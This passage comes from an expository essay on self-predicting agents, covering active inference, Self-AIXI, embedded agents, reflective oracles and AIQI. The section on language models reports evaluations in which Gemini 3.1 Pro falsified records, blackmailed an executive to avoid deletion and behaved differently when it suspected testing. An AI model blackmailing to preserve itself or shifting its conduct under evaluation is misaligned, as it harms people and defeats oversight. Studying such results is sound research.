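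The bias could be built into the motor, as it is in the wiring that weights each possibility by its utility. Then only the best actions are attracting fixed points, so the robot can learn them. Demski objects that such a motor has to encode what the agent wants and help bring it about. A motor that can do this might as well pick the best action itself, which takes the theory back to ordinary maximising.

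The bias could instead be in the forecast. If the news network expects 100 runs but reports 90, there will be about 94.5, and if it does this every week, the number of runs will fall by 5.5% a week. But the network is then no longer reporting its honest probabilities, and Demski asks why anyone would use probability theory without trying to be accurate. Viewers may also notice the bias and correct for it, and then the number of runs rises by 5% a week as before.

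Ngo (2026), in *Agents as Webs of Beliefs*, uses the example of a runner to show what goes wrong. The runner thinks she has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She gives herself a 25% chance of training, so her overall chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 12%. Now she adopts winning as a goal by fixing its probability at 28%. Her beliefs are consistent again if her chance of training rises to 75%, because 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 28%.

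She now trains more often, but a maximiser who wanted only to win would train for certain. If she fixed her chance of winning at 50%, no amount of training could make her beliefs consistent, so she would have to believe something false, for instance that training works better than it does.

Ngo suggests applying a slight upward force to the belief in winning instead of setting it to a fixed value. Evidence keeps the figures of 36% and 4% nearly unchanged, but it can't do the same for her forecast of training, because any value she forecasts comes true. Like the robot whose motor copies its belief, she can therefore be moved close to certainty by even a very weak force. If the force multiplies the odds of training by 1.01 at each revision, 1,000 revisions take them from 1:3 to about 7,000:1. In the limit of an infinitely weak force, she would do what a maximiser does without distorting her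 other beliefs.

Ngo prefers this to Demski's second requirement because searching all the fixed points for the best one is a form of maximising and brings back the problem of the two bills. But a weak force may leave the agent stuck at a mediocre fixed point nearby when a search could have found a better one further away. Ngo lists this as one of the unsolved problems.

### Knowing what to do and expecting to do it

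On this account, an agent does what it judges best only if it also expects to do it, and old habits or a low opinion of itself may lead it to expect otherwise. Ngo thinks this explains procrastination better than the maximiser model does. It would also explain why a former alcoholic benefits from building an identity around being sober, since that identity strengthens his expectation that he won't drink.

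An earlier post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, goes further and concludes that people who predict themselves well enough should never act against their own better judgement. Its example is self-confidence, where people who think they can improve make the effort and do improve, while those who think they can't don't try, so either belief can come true. A commenter replied that someone may know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. Professor Procrastinate, who correctly expects not to write his review, is such a person. His forecast is a fixed point, but he can't simply adopt the better forecast.

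### Can a prediction do the work of a desire?

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that one prediction can't be both a belief, which should change to fit the world, and a desire, which is a reason to change the world. Someone reaching for a mug has to know that their hand is still at their side and also want it to be on the mug. According to active inference, the brain predicts that the hand is on the mug and temporarily discounts the signals that it isn't. But people notice when something disturbs their reach and correct it midway, which would be difficult if they were ignoring those signals. Yon, Heyes and Press accept that the spinal cord may work as the theory describes, but doubt that the whole brain does. They also point out that people with an addiction can crave a drug that they expect not to enjoy.

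Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, reports a related challenge that a prediction alone doesn't explain why an agent acts, since the agent could just revise a prediction that fails. Krupnik collects four replies from the theory's defenders. The first is that some predictions are innate and resist revision, such as the prediction that the body will stay within its normal limits. The second is that the mathematics already includes the agent's preferences, as outcomes it expects. The third is that the confidence attached to a prediction can represent the strength of a desire. The fourth is that desire may be less an abstract drive than a predicted action, which depends on what the surroundings allow and how the body feels.

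These replies explain how some predictions could lead to action. But a starving animal whose brain keeps predicting that it will be well fed also needs an accurate estimate of its hunger. If one prediction stays the same despite the evidence and the other changes with it, they differ much as desires and beliefs do. Yon and colleagues note that newer versions of the theory separate predictions about the world from predictions about possible actions, and they would welcome theorists using this to restore the distinction between beliefs and desires.

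Steven Byrnes, a critic of the theory, also argues that the brain needs a different way of learning how to act, because the senses show what a failed prediction should have been, but nothing shows which action would have worked in place of a failed one. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers that perception and action affect each other so closely that it is useful to study them as one system, even if they use separate methods. It holds that goals are just beliefs about the future, and that active inference includes reinforcement learning as a special case. But being more general doesn't make the theory a better description of brains, and the reply itself calls the theory "doomed" as a general account of agency, because most agents can't combine all their beliefs into one consistent whole.

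### Language models as self-predictors

In a narrow sense, a language model's acts come from its forecasts. It writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one and repeating. If it draws with exactly these probabilities, it works like the motor that copies the belief. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes likely tokens even likelier. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two tokens.

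*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 post by someone Ngo mentored, goes further, arguing that language models have no utility function and that, across many tokens, they tend to produce whatever makes the most coherent story of their situation. It adds that training pushes them to model themselves, because predicting what people will do often requires knowing what those people expect of the model.

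The post defines actions as beliefs that are more likely to come true when the agent holds them. "I will grab the glass of water" is an action if believing it makes it happen. A goal is an outcome the agent expects that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal, because it will happen whatever the agent does.

The main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's tests in *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026). The researchers put Gemini 3.1 Pro in made-up situations that tempted it to act unethically, for example by falsifying patient records before an audit. A second model read Gemini's reasoning and picked out the runs in which Gemini clearly recognised that the situation was artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in those runs as overall. It did so less often when it thought it was facing a trap or a safety test, and more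 often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role.

In one test, Gemini played an AI that was about to be deleted and had found out about an executive's affair. It drafted a blackmail email, called the prompt a clear AI safety test, said the draft "perfectly fits the scenario" and then sent the email. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that a maximiser would have a stable preference between blackmail and deletion, whereas Gemini did what best continued the story.

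The evidence fits this view but doesn't establish it. A maximiser that wanted to complete whatever task it thought it had been given would also cheat at puzzles and behave well in safety tests. Google DeepMind has no direct evidence that Gemini's reading of a situation caused its behaviour, and found the blackmail run hard to explain as coherent behaviour of any kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which also write by predicting tokens, handled the same tests as intended. Self-prediction could explain this difference if the models learned different expectations about themselves, but that explanation requires a way to measure those expectations before seeing what the models do.

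The post also cites an experiment in which an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful act and being shut down. Changing the description of the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing its goal. This comes closer to testing the theory, because it changes what the model believes about itself. But a description of who the model is can also imply what it should do.

Models seem to have some knowledge of their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 variations of questions about health, business and ethics. A model's explanation of its own answer helped predict how it would answer a variation. It helped more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were seriously misleading. These results don't show that a model's predictions about itself cause its behaviour.

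*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* says that its view still lacks a full mathematical model. Its simple definition of an action also covers the action's consequences, since believing "I will be hydrated" can make that come true too. An appendix tries to fix this by counting as actions only the smallest set of beliefs through which the agent affects whatever carries out its acts. Long-term goals are another difficulty. A child who dreams of an Olympic medal doesn't expect to win one, so by the post's definition winning isn't yet a goal. The post suggests that such a child has a built-in bias towards believing "I will win a medal", strong enough to make the child's beliefs about diet and training fit it, but how a predictor would contain such a bias hasn't yet been worked out.

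## Self-AIXI and its successors: learning agents that forecast their own actions

Demski's robot can act only by forecasting. Learning theorists have studied a less radical design, in which an agent chooses its next action in the ordinary way but relies on a forecast of its own later actions.

Self-AIXI builds on AIXI, an idealised maximiser that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that could be producing its percepts. Simpler environments start with more weight, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its starting weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward over the whole future.

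No computer can run AIXI exactly, and an approximation has to search a tree of possible futures. With two actions and two percepts possible at each step, there are about a million futures ten steps long and about a trillion twenty steps long.

### One planned step

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace most of this search with a forecast. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a model of the environment, ξ, and a self-model, ζ, which is a weighted mixture of policies that it might be following. If h is the history so far, the value of an action a is

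Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × r + γ × V(h, a, e)], summed over all percepts e,

where r is the reward in the percept e, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The factor 1 − γ keeps all values between 0 and 1. V is the value of carrying on as the self-model predicts:

V(h) = Σ ζ(a | h) × Q(h, a), summed over all actions a.

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. AIXI differs only in the second formula, where it uses the highest Q(h, a) instead of the average. So Self-AIXI chooses the best current action while expecting to behave later as it has so far.

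The self-model has to take into account the action being considered. Suppose Self-AIXI thinks it equally likely that its policy is "always A" or "always B". Choosing A first gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses A again and 0 otherwise, while choosing B first gives 0.6 whatever follows. Only the policy "always A" would choose A first, so an agent considering A should expect to choose A again and value A at 1. One formula in the original paper instead uses the agent's beliefs from before the action, which makes A worth 0.5 and leads the agent to choose B. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out this error, which they think is unintended, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The error would turn Self-AIXI from an evidential decision theorist about its own future into a causal one.

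### Why one step might be enough

At first, Self-AIXI plans one step well but predicts its later actions poorly. As it acts, its self-model learns to predict the results of one-step planning. Adding one planned step to that forecast amounts to planning two steps. The self-model then learns to predict the results of two-step planning, and so on.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI, measured by its own beliefs about the environment, shrinks to zero under three assumptions. The true environment must be among those the agent considers, and its own policy must be among the policies in its self-model. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", meaning that after an action it wouldn't choose, the play its self-model predicts must not fall much further short of the best play than it does after the actions it does choose.

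The third assumption matters because small errors add up over time. Suppose the agent could gain less than b on average by improving a single action. Its total shortfall is then less than

b / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

where α measures how much worse the forecast is allowed to be after other actions. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10b if α is 0 and 100b if α is 0.1. Once α reaches 1/9, there is no limit at all.

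Catt and colleagues only conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition outside some exotic cases. They also tested computable approximations of both agents, and Self-AIXI's did better than AIXI's in three environments and equally well in two.

### An act as evidence about the world

Self-AIXI's actions teach it about itself but not about its environment, because it keeps the two models separate. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine them. Their embedded agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent updates its beliefs twice per step, once on its action and once on the percept. When it takes action a, the weight of a universe λ changes to

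w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a | h) is the average of these probabilities over all universes, weighted by the agent's beliefs. This average is the agent's self-model. The second update has the same form, with the percept in place of the action.

The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

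Suppose the agent is only 60% sure that the other player is its twin, and thinks that if it isn't, the two choose independently. It thinks each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| Universe | Weight at first | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins, both cooperate | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Twins, both defect | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Strangers, both cooperate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
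| Strangers, only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Strangers, only the other cooperates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Strangers, both defect | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.2, and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. In general, cooperating is worth 2t − 1 more than defecting, where t is the probability that the other player is a twin, so the agent cooperates whenever t is above 1/2.

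One player's move does not affect the other's in any of these universes. The link between the moves comes only from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. A causal decision theorist with the same beliefs would not update them on its own act. It would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 0.5 whichever move it considered, so it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and would defect.

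Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it resembles how current AI models predict text and actions. One risk is that an embedded agent could repeat the mistake of the trader's imitator, which treated its own purchases as evidence about the market. This would happen if the agent's universes described a better-informed trader instead of the agent itself.

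### Learning that the other player is a twin

An agent may have to discover that another agent is similar to it. Meulemans and colleagues analyse two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. Each agent cares only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is its twin, and assumes that if it isn't, the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

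Suppose the starting probability of facing a twin is 10%. Suppose also that 5% of the policies in the pool defect for ever against a player who defects, and that half of the others still defecting stop after each round. At first, both agents defect. Strangers are less likely than twins to keep making the same move, so each round of joint defection makes a twin more probable. That probability rises to 17%, 28%, 40% and then 50.4% after the fourth round. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

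If their probability had started at 4%, it would never have risen above 45%, and they would have defected for ever. The outcome depends on the starting beliefs, which the prisoner's dilemma doesn't specify. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability because it fits a simpler universe. A universe with two copies of one program has a description about half as long as a universe with two different programs of similar size.

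An agent with separate models can also learn to cooperate if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies its moves. This hypothesis is false, because the players move at the same time, but two identical agents never see evidence against it, so they cooperate because of a mistaken causal belief. Meulemans and colleagues find it harder to justify giving such an ad hoc hypothesis a high prior weight.

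### A grain of uncertainty

An embedded agent works out what would follow from an action by dividing by the probability that it will take that action. As with the two bills, the result is undefined if the probability is zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's beliefs must give every history and every next action a positive probability. Including a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

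The agents still maximise. An agent with unlimited time to plan ignores its self-model when it chooses and takes the action with the best expected consequences. The randomness is only in the agent's predictions of its own actions. It might assign defection a probability of one in a thousand and still be certain to cooperate once it has done the calculation.

The condition ensures that the estimate is defined, but the estimate can still be wrong. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.999 to a universe in which both twins cooperate and 0.001 to the random universe. Defecting is then possible only in the random universe, where the other player cooperates half the time, so defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Cooperating is worth 1.9995. The agent therefore defects, even though it was nearly certain that it would cooperate. If the 0.001 had instead gone to a universe in which both twins defect,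 defecting would be worth 1 and the agent would cooperate. The agent's choice depends on a belief with almost no weight because that belief is its only information about the action it doesn't expect to take.

Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any deterministic behaviour can be a best response to beliefs that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may stick to its routine because it believes any change would be catastrophic, and so never test that belief.

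### Planning a fixed number of steps

Meulemans and colleagues also study embedded agents that plan a fixed number of steps and rely on the self-model for the rest. They prove that such agents eventually do almost as well, by their own beliefs, as they would by planning over the whole future. But this proof also assumes that the agents are sensible off-policy. The researchers report that this assumption fails for beliefs like AIXI's, which cover all computable possibilities and favour simple ones, so the proof doesn't apply to the most general agents of this type.

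A longer version of the trap in the three cards game shows how a fixed number of steps can be too few. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.3 or enter a maze. In the maze, it gets a reward of 1 if it makes ten correct moves in a row, counting the entry, and nothing if it makes any mistake. Each move inside the maze is a choice between two paths, and at every junction the agent has never seen, the self-model expects the agent to take either path with equal probability.

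An agent that plans eight moves relies on its self-model for the other two. It values the maze at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it takes the 0.3 instead. It never sees the junctions, so its self-model never improves. An agent that plans nine moves values the maze at 0.5, enters, and plans again at each junction until it has won. But it too would take the 0.3 if the maze had one more junction, and for any fixed number of planned moves, some maze is too long.

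The agent would escape if its self-model had learned from other tasks that it usually chooses well, but nothing guarantees that. A safer remedy is for the agent to plan further ahead as time goes on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge without the extra assumption.

### A grain of truth

All of these convergence proofs also require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's beliefs must give positive probability to what is actually the case. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993. They proved that if players in a repeated game have a grain of truth about one another and maximise their expected payoffs given their beliefs, they eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium.

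The condition is hard to meet when the agents' policies depend on their beliefs. Suppose Alice's list of hypotheses doesn't include Bob's policy. Adding it changes her beliefs, which may change her best policy. Bob must then add her new policy to his list, which may change his best policy, so Alice's list may again be missing the policy Bob uses. An agent that forecasts itself has this problem even when it is alone, because its policy depends on its self-model and its self-model has to include its policy.

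Small sets of policies can satisfy the condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until another player defects, and then defect for ever. Wyeth and colleagues explain that, whatever a player believes about which of these policies the other is following, some policy in the set is a best response. But a player restricted to this set can't learn much about anyone who behaves differently.

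### Oracles that answer at random

Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem for a very large class of policies by using reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether a given program outputs A with a probability above p, even if the given program consults the same oracle. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

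This freedom prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output A with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always said "yes", the program would always output B, and if it always said "no", the program would always output A, so either answer would be false. The only consistent behaviour is for the oracle to say "yes" half the time. The program then outputs A with a probability of exactly 1/2, at which the oracle may answer at random. Bob also defies every prediction he sees, but his machine had to show him a definite number, whereas the oracle can randomise its answer.

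Programs with access to the oracle can carry out every computable policy, as well as the best responses to beliefs about such programs. The best policy for a player with these beliefs is therefore among the policies that the player considers. To choose between two actions, a program queries the oracle about which has the higher value. If the values differ, the oracle always identifies the better action, and the program takes it. If the values are equal, the oracle's answer may be random.

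Agents that always maximise can still produce the mixed equilibria of game theory, because they can choose either action when two tie. If a maximiser in matching pennies always broke ties the same way, a learning opponent would come to predict it, and heads and tails would no longer be equally good for the maximiser. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who start with suitably broad beliefs eventually play almost as in an equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, if they care little about future rounds, each ends up showing heads about half the time.

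Two earlier results seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that no set of policies can satisfy four natural-looking conditions together. One of them requires, roughly, that for every random policy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions that the random policy has a reasonable chance of taking. The oracle's class violates this condition because it contains policies that no deterministic member can imitate in this way. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding a small random amount to each payoff makes players almost never exactly indifferent, so they will never randomise and will fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values tie exactly.

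These replies show that the construction is consistent, but it still requires all players to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning a computer can get ever closer to their answers but can never tell how close it is.

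The assumption is more natural for one agent that models itself. Wyeth and colleagues use it to construct a version of Self-AIXI whose self-model includes its own policy, a property Catt and colleagues had only assumed. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the agent is sensible off-policy. Meulemans and colleagues extend the oracle approach to agents with joint beliefs. As an alternative, they also offer a universal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

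### What deterministic agents can't achieve

An agent with a grain of truth can still act on false beliefs about actions it never tries. Theorists therefore also compare an agent's long-run performance with that of the best policy for its actual environment. A strong standard requires the agent's shortfall from that policy to shrink to zero with probability 1 in every environment under consideration. A more lenient version requires only that the shortfall eventually stays below some small number ε.

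Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, report a theorem that Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011. For the broad classes of environments studied in this field, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, meets even the lenient standard if ε is below 1/4 on a value scale of 0 to 1.

A deterministic agent can do badly in an environment that simulates it. Consider an environment with two buttons that runs a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 only for the button the agent is not about to press. A deterministic agent always gets 0, although another policy would get 1 every time. If the agent and the environment instead both consult a reflective oracle, and the environment rewards the button that is less likely according to the oracle, the only consistent outcome is that the agent presses each button half the time and the oracle's answers are also random. The agent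 then averages 0.5, and no other policy could do better, because the rewarded button is unpredictable.

Thompson sampling meets a weaker standard. Each hypothesis is a whole environment, and the agent, like the one in the corridor, has to follow a hypothesis for a while before it draws again. If it follows each one until later rewards carry at most 1% of the total discount weight, it draws again after 44 steps when γ = 0.9. The rule lowers this threshold over time, so the agent follows its hypotheses for longer and longer.

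The average shortfall of a Thompson sampler shrinks to zero, but large shortfalls can still recur, ever more rarely. For example, if an agent did as badly as possible in step t with probability 1/t, its average shortfall would go to zero, but it would have about 14 such steps in the first million and would never stop having them. This weaker standard is still enough for games. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling with a shared oracle, the probability that each is playing an almost best response goes to 1. The players needn't know the rules of the game at the start, or even that there are other players.

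### AIQI

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, doesn't use a model of the environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action if it keeps behaving as it does, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. With a small probability τ, it instead picks an action uniformly at random.

AIQI learns these predictions from its own past rewards, but it has to wait to find out how much reward followed an action. It therefore adds up the reward over a limited number of steps and records only some of these totals, at regular intervals. Under Kim and Lee's theorem, for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, it can look 73 steps ahead, record a total every 117 steps, and explore with probability 0.0005. With two actions, it then takes the worse-looking one about once in 4,000 steps.

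Given a grain of truth, AIQI meets the lenient standard for any ε above zero, whereas no deterministic agent can meet it for ε below 1/4. AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below ε, but it need not vanish, because the agent never stops exploring. A Thompson sampler's average shortfall vanishes, but its shortfall at any particular time may be large. AIQI also needs to break ties at random to get its grain of truth from a reflective oracle.

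AIQI can fail when it learns from someone else's behaviour. If its records come from a clumsy player, it predicts the rewards that player would get and chooses its actions accordingly, much as the card player did. Kim and Lee prove that in such cases AIQI can fail to learn to act optimally, even when some other policy would. AIXI would succeed there because it learns how the environment works and then plans for itself.

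| Agent | Use of randomness | Shortfall from the best policy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | Nearly 1/4 or more, again and again, in some environments |
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment and follows the best policy for it | Average goes to zero |
| AIQI | Sometimes takes a random action | Eventually stays below ε |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | Sometimes takes a random action | Eventually stays below ε |

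### Self-AIXI with exploration and with softmax

The last row of the table comes from Kim and Lee's change to Self-AIXI. They let it explore the way AIQI does, and prove that it then meets the lenient standard without having to be sensible off-policy. Exploration gives every sequence of actions some chance of being taken, so the agent can't go on being wrong about what it would do after an action it normally avoids. The guarantee may take an extremely long time to have any effect. With two actions and τ = 0.0005, the chance of taking ten particular actions in a row, all of which look inferior, is about 10⁻³⁶.

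Self-AIXI could instead apply the softmax rule to its values Q(h, a), and its self-model would learn to expect this. Like SARSA in the cliff-walking example, the agent would account for its own future mistakes when valuing an action. Kim and Lee's proof relies on every action keeping some minimum probability and on the loss from each random choice being small. The softmax rule meets both conditions, so a similar proof should work.

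With two actions, the softmax rule loses at most about 0.28/β per choice. At β = 280, this is 0.001, which is as much as Kim and Lee's proof allows for exploration when τ is 0.0005. But Kim and Lee's version tries both actions equally often, whereas the softmax agent takes an action that looks 0.01 worse about 6% of the time, and one that looks 0.1 worse less than once in a trillion choices. The softmax agent would therefore quickly correct a small error in its estimates, but in practice it would never correct a large one.

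That is an advantage only if mistakes are reversible. As in the problem of the two bills, an agent that never stops exploring will eventually press a fatal button if there is one. This isn't a failure under the strong standard, which compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, because once the agent has destroyed itself, every policy is equally good. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents that meet the strong standard are certain to die in environments where death is possible. They therefore compare Self-AIXI with AIXI, which doesn't meet the standard, rather than with the best policy for the true environment.
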